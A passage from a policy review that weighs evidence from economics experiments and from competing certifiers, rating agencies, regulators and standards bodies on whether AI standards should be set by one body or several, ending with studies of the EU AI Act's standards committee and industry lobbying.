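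In another treatment, the decision maker could only accept the first adviser's proposal or keep a fixed figure of 50, while the second adviser commented. A committee that must vote for or against an industry draft is in much the same position. At the smaller bias, the first adviser got exactly or almost exactly the figure it wanted in about 60% of rounds. The average outcome was 6 or 7 points too high, compared with an error of about 1 point when the decision maker could choose any figure. The loss rose to 0.013, the same as with one adviser, so in this experiment letting one adviser write the proposal cancelled out the benefit of hearing from a second.

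No treatment had two advisers with the same bias (the paper's "homogeneous committee" is a single adviser). The experiment therefore cannot show whether two advisers with opposing biases inform a body better than two with the same bias.

### Combining advice on two questions

In Battaglini's theory, a body can learn everything from two biased groups if it asks each one about the matter on which their interests don't conflict with its own. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested this with 249 students at New York University. The decision maker heard from two advisers who knew the answer, then had to find the right point on each of two circles, with 129,600 possible combinations. Scores ran from 0%, for doing no better than a random guess, to 100%, for the exact answer. In theory, a score of 100% was possible in every version of the experiment.

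In the easiest version, each adviser was unbiased on one circle and biased on the other. Decision makers scored 77% on average in the last five rounds and found the exact answer almost a quarter of the time. Most followed the unbiased adviser on each circle.

In the hardest version, the advisers had opposite biases on one circle and the same bias on the other. A standards body would face a similar problem if a developer wanted fewer days of testing and a campaign group wanted more, but both wanted more public money for the tests. Suppose the right answers are 30 days and $10 million. The developer asks for 20 days and $20 million, and the campaign group asks for 50 days and $30 million. If one day counts as $1 million, each party has exaggerated by the same amount on both questions, the developer by 10 and the campaign group by 20.

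The body can work out the truth by using each question to correct the other:

- The campaign group asked for $10 million more than the developer, so it exaggerated by 10 more. The average of the two figures for days, 35, must therefore be 5 too high.
- The figures for days are 30 apart, so the two exaggerations add up to 30. The average of the two requests for money, $25 million, must therefore be $15 million too high.

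The students did not make this connection. When the advisers had opposite biases, the students averaged the two reports, giving more weight to the less biased adviser if there was one. When both advisers were biased in the same direction, most students took the less exaggerated report and subtracted a fixed amount. They scored only 39%. With the same reports, a rule that treated the circles separately could have scored 59%, and one that combined them 72%. The students lost points both by ignoring the link between the circles and by handling each circle imperfectly.

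A standards body's staff could do this arithmetic on paper, but they would need to know how each group's exaggeration on one question relates to its exaggeration on the other. It is easier to frame the questions so that each group has no stake in the one it answers, and Vespa and Wilson suggest that policymakers do this where they can. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) confirmed in a simpler experiment with two questions that decision makers can learn more from two advisers than from one.

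### Who picks and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

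Under the usual system, plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were above the limit.

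For a random half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been closer to the engineers'.

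Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reforms cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, while air pollution did not change significantly. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increase the estimate, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are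 capped.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would win business even with occasional checks.

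The reforms assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them, and changed who paid. The results show that auditors can report much more honestly when they do not have to compete to please the companies they audit. Dozens of audit firms were active throughout, and some served both groups of plants. The experiment did not vary the number of auditors, so it did not test whether a single auditor for the whole state would have done better or worse than many. The government also set the pollution limits for everyone, so the evidence concerns testing against a standard, not writing one.

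An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and central payment fairly easily. Checking the results would be harder, because some AI evaluations take much longer to repeat than a measurement of a plant's emissions. Gujarat's regulator could also punish violations, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. CAISI has no such power, so honest reports to it would not put developers under the same pressure.

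### What the experiments leave untested

The subjects were students playing for small sums: those at Princeton earned between about $25 and $33, and those in Hong Kong about $16 on average. A person who tells the truth when a lie would gain a few dollars may not do so when a delayed product launch would cost an employer millions, so the extra honesty in these experiments is a weak basis for designing a standards body. Professional staff might also handle conflicting reports better than students with an hour or two of practice. When Battaglini and colleagues kept the same people together for every round, as on a real committee, none of their main findings was reversed.

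The students also knew exactly how biased each adviser was, while a standards body often doesn't know this about its advisers. Battaglini and colleagues cite an experiment by Minozzi and Woon in which advisers' biases were private information, and decision makers again averaged the exaggerated reports.

None of these experiments varies the number of standards bodies writing rules for the same developers. Battaglini and Makarov come closest, but their advisers could not choose which decision maker's action would count, so they could not forum shop. *Welfare in Experimental News Markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2022) also studies competition, but between advisers. It compares one adviser with two rivals who can misreport at a cost.

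A direct test could use the same advisers and hidden facts in every group. Some groups would have one decision maker, and others would have two who each earned money when an adviser adopted their standard. The experimenter could vary whether the adviser, a buyer or a government chose between the two standards, and make a third party bear the loss if the chosen standard was too lax.

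## What happened when standard setters and certifiers competed in other industries

Certifiers and standard setters have competed in other industries for decades, and economists have used their records to measure the effects. The people in these studies had real money at stake, unlike students in laboratory experiments. But nobody assigned competition at random, so economists have to rule out other explanations for each result. There is also more evidence about bodies that apply rules, such as inspectors and rating agencies, than about bodies that write rival rules.

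### Garages that compete for drivers

New York State writes the rules for testing car emissions, fixes the price of a test and licenses private garages to do it. Drivers choose the garage, so one that passes a car that should fail may keep a customer who spends thousands of dollars a year on servicing and repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

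In an analysis of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the controls. On average, 93% of cars passed, so even the lowest estimate means that each additional garage turned about one in every 100 fails into a pass.

This could have an innocent explanation. For example, drivers in areas with many garages might take better care of their cars. Bennett and colleagues made three comparisons that point to cheating instead:

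- Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police force or a university, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages. Nearby rivals had no significant effect on the pass rates of luxury cars.
- A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets several indicators that come back on only after a lot of driving. The rules let cars from 2000 or earlier pass with two of these indicators unset, but newer cars with only one. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

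New garages reacted most strongly to competition. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was 0.96 percentage points lower than that of established garages. But each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. These estimates imply that new garages are more lenient than established ones when both have at least five rivals nearby.

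The study had no direct measure of cheating, and garages chose where to open. It compares more competition with less, so it provides little evidence about what a single testing body would do. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. An additional nearby garage accounts for very little of that. Even a garage with no close competitor can lose drivers willing to go a few miles further.

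### Raters paid by the companies they rate

A credit rating is a grade that shows how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies write and apply their own scales, and since the early 1970s most have charged the borrower instead of the investor. Investors want accurate grades, but borrowers want high ones because these make borrowing cheaper.

Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. A third, Fitch, issued fewer than a tenth of the ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006. They found three changes where Fitch's share was higher:

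- Ratings from the older agencies were higher. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with an upgrade of one step, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. The estimate falls to one in nine after controls for each company's finances and fixed characteristics.
- Ratings were a poorer guide to what investors thought of a bond. The link between ratings and bond yields was a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was high than in those where it was low.
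- Ratings were worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a safer "investment-grade" rating. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Ratings rose most for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good grade.

Forum shopping probably doesn't explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakens an agency's incentive to protect its reputation for accuracy, because a new rival shrinks the future profits that reputation would bring. The temptation to rate generously is strong because many bonds take ten or twenty years to mature, so investors may not discover for a long time that a rating was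 too high.

The study's main weakness is that Fitch did not grow at random. An industry with improving prospects might have both attracted Fitch and earned higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in industries with more borrowing or higher profits, and they got similar results when they used only the growth predictable from Fitch's 1995 share. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) most directly challenges the claim that competition inflated ratings. It controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

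The effect of competition on government debt ratings seems to depend on which agency gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

For decades, A.M. Best was the only agency that rated how well American insurers could pay their claims. When S&P entered the market in the late 1980s, it applied stricter standards than A.M. Best did. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips explain why a new agency might gain customers by being stricter in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (2012).

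Suppose A.M. Best gives the same grade to every insurer whose chance of failing within a year is between 0.1% and 0.9%, and insurers are evenly spread across this range. Customers will assume that an insurer with this grade has a 0.5% risk, which overstates the risk of the safest insurers. A second agency can reserve a similar grade for insurers with a risk below 0.5%. Customers will assume that those insurers have a 0.3% risk, so the safer half have a reason to pay for the second rating.

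To test this, Doherty and colleagues used public accounts to estimate each property insurer's chance of failing within a year. From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer with an S&P rating was 56% less likely to fail than the average insurer with an A.M. Best rating, yet the two agencies' average grades were very similar. When both rated the same insurer, S&P gave the lower grade 38% of the time and the higher one only 4% of the time. S&P still appeared stricter after a correction for the kind of insurer that sought a second rating. A.M. Best responded by giving customers more information, for example by splitting its A+ grade into A++ and A+ in 1992.

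The comparison depends on how the researchers matched the two rating scales, using the agencies' own descriptions of each grade. S&P's policy on unsolicited ratings may also have affected which insurers sought a full one. From 1991 it rated some insurers without their consent, using only public information, and until 1994 it gave none of them more than a BBB. A strong insurer might have bought a full rating just to replace a poor unsolicited one. The difference in risk between the two agencies' insurers had also disappeared by 2000, when S&P was rating many more of them, so S&P's strictness may have been partly a way to establish itself as a newcomer.

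The bond and insurance studies are compatible, because Becker and Milbourn measured how existing agencies reacted to a newcomer, while Doherty and colleagues mainly measured how strict the newcomer was. Also, S&P was a monopolist's first serious rival in insurance, whereas Fitch was the third large agency in the bond market. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition, which would fit both results. The worry about lenient newcomers has since returned to insurance. Gilmore (2025), in *Insurers and private credit*, reports concern that a growing number of small agencies may be understating the risk of loans that insurers invest in.

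### Two examiners for the same bank

In the United States, state-chartered banks are supervised by both state and federal examiners. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of the smaller, healthier banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and grade banks on the same scale from 1 (best) to 5. Because a bank cannot choose which examiner comes next, a consistent difference between the two examiners' grades is unlikely to come from differences between banks.

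*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare grades from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of the downgrades to a 3 or worse, but only 45% of the upgrades. When a federal examiner took over from a state one, the bank's grade worsened by about a third of its typical variation over time. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits during federal turns, although these effects were small.

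The state examiners had less money and fewer skilled staff, and they were more lenient when local unemployment was high. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks they examined, although the paper's first draft (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) had listed capture by the industry among the explanations.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, had complained in a letter that the draft contained no evidence of capture (CSBS 2012). It also argued that the study could not treat state and federal examinations as independent, because the examiners coordinate closely. But close coordination should make the grades more alike, so it does not explain why they differed.

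It also makes a stronger objection, that a harsher grade is not necessarily more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues reply that states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and that banks with a bigger gap between their state and federal grades were more likely to fail later. However, a local recession could cause both leniency and bank failures, and they themselves find that examiners are more lenient when the local economy is weak. The journal version, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), says only that inconsistency "may adversely impact" how well regulation works.

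Because the rotation leaves banks no choice of regulator, the results show that two bodies can apply identical rules differently even when neither is trying to win the bank's business. Banks do choose earlier, when they decide which kind of charter to hold. State banking departments advertise their "accessibility", and Agarwal and colleagues cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which described how the mortgage lender Countrywide changed regulators in 2007 to escape closer scrutiny.

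Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners both oversaw a bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient once the examiners took turns. This supports the earlier point that two bodies are stricter when a company has to satisfy both, although here the change was meant to reduce paperwork.

A private body can be stricter than a government one. *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) finds that the rating agency A.M. Best judges insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more strictly than American regulators do, even though insurers pay for its ratings.

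### Bodies that write rival rules

Forest certification is closer to the choice between AI standards bodies, because the rival organisations write different rules for the same forests. Environmental campaigners and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in the early 1990s. The American paper industry's trade association responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Together, they now cover about a third of the commercially harvested timberland in the United States. Landowners choose which label to adopt, if any, but retailers and other large buyers can press them to choose a particular one.

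Overdevest argued in 2010 that this rivalry had raised standards, because public comparisons with the FSC embarrassed the industry into improving its own schemes. In Finland, the FSC and a rival label, PEFC, have become more alike, partly because each reacted to the other and partly because international buyers wanted similar things from both.

Later evidence from the United States is less encouraging. Both the FSC's and the SFI's rules became more prescriptive between 2008 and 2016, according to a comparison covering 48 social and environmental issues, such as how large an area a company may clear and how close to a stream it may cut. But the FSC added more than the SFI, so the gap between them grew. The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may have benefited them.

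A label can cover more subjects, make more of its rules mandatory, or require better performance, and these changes don't always happen together. An industry body can therefore write more rules without asking much more of its members. Similarly, an AI standards body could add twenty pages on record-keeping without requiring more testing.

The forest studies also don't compare forestry with an industry that had only one label. Campaigns against timber companies and demands from buyers might have led the SFI to improve even without competition from the FSC. Competition has also hurt the stricter label. The FSC's worldwide growth has stalled in recent years, and in some countries rival labels are one reason. This resembles Fischer and Lyon's model, in which an industry label takes members from a campaign group's label. Stricter rules are also useful only if they change what happens in the forest,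 and Kadam (2022), in *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification*, says it is not yet clear whether the different standards affect environmental outcomes.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested their model of forum shopping on a larger set of cases, several dozen technical standards bodies, in the 2007 published version of their paper. The sponsor in these cases is a company that wants its technology adopted as a standard, and its concession might be a promise to license its patents on reasonable terms or for free.

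As the model predicts, bodies that were friendlier to sponsors demanded smaller concessions. In these industries, friendlier bodies also tended to have better standards.

The link between friendliness and small concessions was weaker in fields with few standards bodies, which also fits the model. AI safety is currently more like these fields than those with many bodies.

These are correlations across bodies, so they do not show what would happen if a new body entered a field or two existing ones merged. The concessions also concern patents, and a manufacturer that adopts a poor technology suffers the consequences itself, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on others.

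### Countries that choose among international bodies

Governments can shop for forums as well. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew on the history of other international agreements to ask whether the world should have one organisation for AI. They concluded that efficiency and political power favour a central body, but that it might be slow and brittle, and that countries might be reluctant to join if its rules were strict. They thought forum shopping and policy coordination could count for either side, depending on how the central body was designed.

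International trade shows both the power of a central body and its weaknesses. The World Trade Organization can authorise sanctions against members that break its rules, a power few environmental treaties can match. But a central body with many members can be slow. Twenty-three countries completed the first round of trade talks in about seven months in 1947, while the Uruguay Round, with 123, took from 1986 to 1994. A single failure in a central body can also affect every member. The United States blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body, and in December 2019 the body lost the ability to hear cases.

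Climate agreements illustrate the conflict between strict rules and wide membership. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country set its own target, and almost every country joined.

Forum shopping has helped both strong and weak parties. In the 1980s, rich countries that wanted tougher protection for patents and copyright moved the subject from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the trade talks, where they had more bargaining power. In the 1990s, campaigners and a group of mostly smaller countries wanted to ban landmines, but disarmament talks required consensus and failed to produce a ban. They started separate negotiations and had a treaty by 1997, although the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

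Separate bodies can also undermine each other's work. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments eventually corrected this by amending the protocol in 2016, without merging it with the climate agreements.

All these examples show what can happen, but not how often it happens. Trade and landmines also differ so much that the number of organisations is only one of many possible reasons one negotiation succeeded and another failed.

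### What separates the lax outcomes from the strict ones

The table compares the cases with measurable outcomes.

| | What the competitors did | Who chose among them | Who bore the harm of a lax decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car emissions tests** | Applied the state's rules | The driver | Mostly other people | More leniency with more rivals nearby |
| **Corporate bond ratings** | Wrote and applied their own scales | The borrower, though two agencies rated nearly every bond | Investors, often years later | Higher and less accurate ratings, but the rise in ratings is disputed |
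| **Insurer ratings** | Wrote and applied their own scales | The insurer | Mainly business customers | A stricter newcomer, at least for the first decade |
| **Bank examinations** | Applied shared rules | The law, by rotation | Mainly the deposit insurer and the public | State examiners more lenient than federal ones |
| **Forest labels** | Wrote rival rules | The landowner, under pressure from buyers | Mostly the public | More rules from both, but costlier ones from the campaigners' label |
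| **Technical standards** | Wrote or adopted standards | The company sponsoring the technology | Users | Larger concessions at tougher bodies |

Who pays matters, but it does not explain all the differences. The party being assessed paid in the first three cases, yet S&P was strict when it entered insurance. Becker and Milbourn also point to a study by Hong and Kacperczyk, which found that competition improved stock analysts' work. Investors pay for that research indirectly, and the companies being analyzed do not. Stock analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon find out who was right. Either difference from bond ratings could explain the better result.

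The effect of competition may depend on what the customer wants the approval for. A driver in New York needs a pass that the state will accept, and the state accepts one from any licensed garage, so a strict garage has nothing extra to offer. An insurer wants a rating that will convince business customers and their brokers, who often refuse to consider an insurer that A.M. Best grades below A−. Households care less about ratings because state funds protect them if their insurer fails. Consistent with this, insurers that sold mostly to households were less likely to seek a rating from S&P.

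Bond ratings fall in between. Some investors read them critically, but many rules for banks, insurers and pension funds have accepted a given grade from any officially recognised agency. The same problem could arise if a government gave AI developers legal protection for holding a certificate from any approved body, as Ball proposes. Developers that wanted only the protection would have no reason to choose a strict certifier, just as drivers have no reason to choose a strict garage.

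The rules for combining several opinions can also encourage leniency. Until July 2005, a leading bond index classified a bond by the lower of its ratings from Moody's and S&P. It then added Fitch and began to use the middle of the three ratings. The middle of three ratings can never be worse than the lower of any two of them, so a borrower with two ratings could add a third without risking its place in the index. If the index had used the lowest of all the ratings, adding a third would have been a risk. The change came too late to explain most of Becker and Milbourn's results, but any government that accepted several assessments of an AI system would face a similar choice about how to combine them.

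How much room the rules leave for judgement also matters. Nearby rivals made New York garages more lenient with older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones, for which the state allowed only one unset indicator instead of the two allowed for older cars. The garages, prices and drivers were much the same, so a small change to the test removed most of the measurable harm from competition without closing any garages. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest after the reforms to how they were chosen, paid and checked, although dozens of audit firms remained in business. The bank examiners disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, the part of the grade that depends most on judgement.

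The clearest evidence that competition leads to laxity comes from garages that inspect cars under a government's rules rather than writing their own. Outsiders can read and compare the rules that rival bodies write, as campaigners did with the forest labels, but it is much harder for them to notice when an inspector passes a car that should have failed.

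## Studies of how AI standards are being set

Researchers studying how AI standards are set have mostly interviewed participants, counted who takes part and read official documents. The European Union comes closest to having a single standards body, because its AI Act gives special legal weight to one committee's standards. Elsewhere, many bodies write voluntary standards on overlapping subjects.

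### How the AI Act relies on one committee

The AI Act places some of its heaviest obligations on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. These providers must manage risks, use suitable data and make their systems accurate. But the Act sets no specific level of accuracy and requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable". Lawmakers left such details to *harmonised standards*, which a recognised European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

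In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, produces them in four steps:

1. Experts in working groups agree on a draft.
2. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment through the national standards bodies that are their members.
3. The national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

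A company that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity only after the fourth step. Most providers of high-risk systems can then assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

JTC 21 was asked to cover only high-risk systems. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models, including frontier models, so Europe has a single process for each subject rather than one for both. Studies of JTC 21 are therefore evidence about how a single delegated body works, but only indirect evidence about standards for the most dangerous models.

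### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts and their employers. For *Bias baked in*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they were involved in JTC 21, or whom others described as involved. It found 143.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
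| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Most of the European companies had one representative each, while Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

The list is incomplete, and the researchers could not confirm every membership. They identified 143 experts, but the Commission told them that more than 200 were involved. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 identifications were correct, companies and consultancies held between 39% of the places (if none of the other 57 experts worked for them) and 68% (if all of them did). Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to mention their membership online, but consultants and corporate staff may have more to gain from doing so than civil servants do.

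The European Commission first acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants, and called this natural for highly technical standards. In February 2026, it gave a different answer to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. According to the questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission holds no official statistics of its own.

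Consultants may account for much of the disagreement. Without them, company staff make up only 38% of the campaign group's list. If consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, both figures could be right. Consultants are hard to classify because they don't have to declare publicly who is paying them.

The models of lobbying show that a body can discount biased advice if it knows which way the adviser leans. But according to the campaign group's interviewees, speakers at JTC 21 meetings are introduced only by name and country. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. Someone who took them for seven independent opinions would have given the company's view far too much weight.

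### What the head count can show about influence

National standards bodies cast the formal votes after agreeing a position with their own members, so a majority of the experts does not guarantee a majority of the votes. A large company can join the national body of each country where it has an office and argue for the same position in several countries before the European meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the AI committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national body's agreed position.

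The number of active participants is also much smaller than the number of members, so membership counts give little information about who writes the standards. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards.

Civil society groups have some influence. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions receive EU money to take part in standard setting, though they cannot vote. The small-business organisation convenes the working group for the standards on risk management and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The grants are modest, however, with the European Commission putting the trade unions' average at €366,000 a year for work on all standards, not just those for AI.

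Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the standard-setting process was neither transparent nor balanced. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that supply AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a reasonable objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but not to requiring disclosure. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration, but she encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open and suggested how. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision.

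### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. When its officials reviewed all the drafts that February, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two standards bodies' governing boards adopted in October 2025. The boards asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

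The EU then postponed the law's high-risk rules, which had been due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment's preamble cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

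The Act now has its first harmonised standard. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), dated 2 December, reports that the Commission has cited EN 18286, the final version of the quality management standard prEN 18286.

Relying on one committee made its delays more serious, since there was no other set of harmonised standards to cite. The postponement also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Each extra month therefore means more systems will be exempt.

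Some of the campaign group's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing the committee to keep the work at international level. They offered no proof, but a company that wanted more time would have an incentive to prolong the arguments in committee if the law took effect only once the standards were ready. The amendment avoids this by setting new dates that apply whether or not the standards are finished.

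### How the Commission controls the committee

The Commission can influence the standards, although it cannot write them or vote on them. It decides what to ask for and receives a progress report every six months. Seven of its officials were registered as observers at JTC 21 when it replied to the Ombudsman. It can refuse to cite a finished standard, and it can withdraw a citation if a national government or the European Parliament objects to the standard.

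*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) compares the Commission's relations with CEN-CENELEC, ETSI (the telecommunications standards body) and ISO/IEC. It draws on policy documents, observations at conferences, ten research interviews and many off-the-record conversations. The paper distinguishes between *delegation*, in which a government grants authority that it can later take back, and *orchestration*, in which it enlists a body that already has its own authority. A government can give orders to a body under delegation, but has to persuade or reward one under orchestration. In practice the two overlap, and the Commission uses both formal powers and softer methods such as funding, meetings and public criticism.

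The European Commission's choice of CEN-CENELEC to write AI standards was itself a form of control. The Commission left out ETSI, the third European standards body the EU recognises, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A government that can choose among several bodies can avoid one it distrusts, even if only one ends up writing the standards.

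If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can issue *common specifications*, which are technical rules of its own. This possibility puts JTC 21 under some of the pressure it would face from a rival standard setter. How much pressure depends on whether the Commission could write adequate rules in time. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage", though it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

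Hennessy and Mügge warn that frequent intervention by officials could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standard setting. Companies have less reason to spend years reaching a consensus if officials are likely to override it.

### More than 500 standards

Outside this legal framework, the problem is more often too many standards than too few. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a British database. ISO/IEC, IEEE and the ITU each accounted for more than 50. The number of distinct standards is lower because the database lists some successive versions separately.

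Schiff argues that overlapping standards leave companies unsure which to trust and how to combine them. He worries that firms will respond by ticking boxes, and that auditors may promote rival standards or come to favour the easiest ones. But his figures cover the number of standards and their subjects, not how often two standards duplicate or contradict each other. He also cites research that identified more than 250 technical standards in the design of a single laptop. That many standards need not be confusing, since one might cover the battery and another the screen.

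Interviews provide more direct evidence of confusion. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work for rival institutions or decide whether to adopt standards. The interviewees generally felt overwhelmed by the options. They also said that few organisations had adopted international AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish similar documents. Companies also have little reason to adopt a voluntary safety standard that mainly protects other people.

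To measure duplication properly, someone would have to compare standards on the same subject clause by clause. If most of the 517 entries cover different subjects, they form a divided structure, and merging the bodies that wrote them would remove few requirements.

### What companies tell officials

Two American studies look at how companies use information to influence policymakers. They are about government AI policy in general rather than standards bodies, but NIST and CAISI also depend on what companies choose to tell them.

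Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, research and civil society, and none worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI models. They looked at a list of ways in which industry might influence policy and said which mattered most:

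| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Information overload | 1 |

*Information management* means withholding unfavourable facts or releasing favourable ones selectively. One interviewee cited OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Others complained that companies shared examples of responsible use to suggest that regulation was unnecessary. The disclosure models predict similar behaviour. *Information overload* means giving officials more material than they can assess. Only one interviewee raised it, pointing to the large number of industry comments on NIST's risk framework.

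The numbers show how many interviews raised each channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors.

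The second study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looks at what companies write to American agencies, which often invite public comments before they act. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments, near-identical ones from mass campaigns and a few other types of document, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

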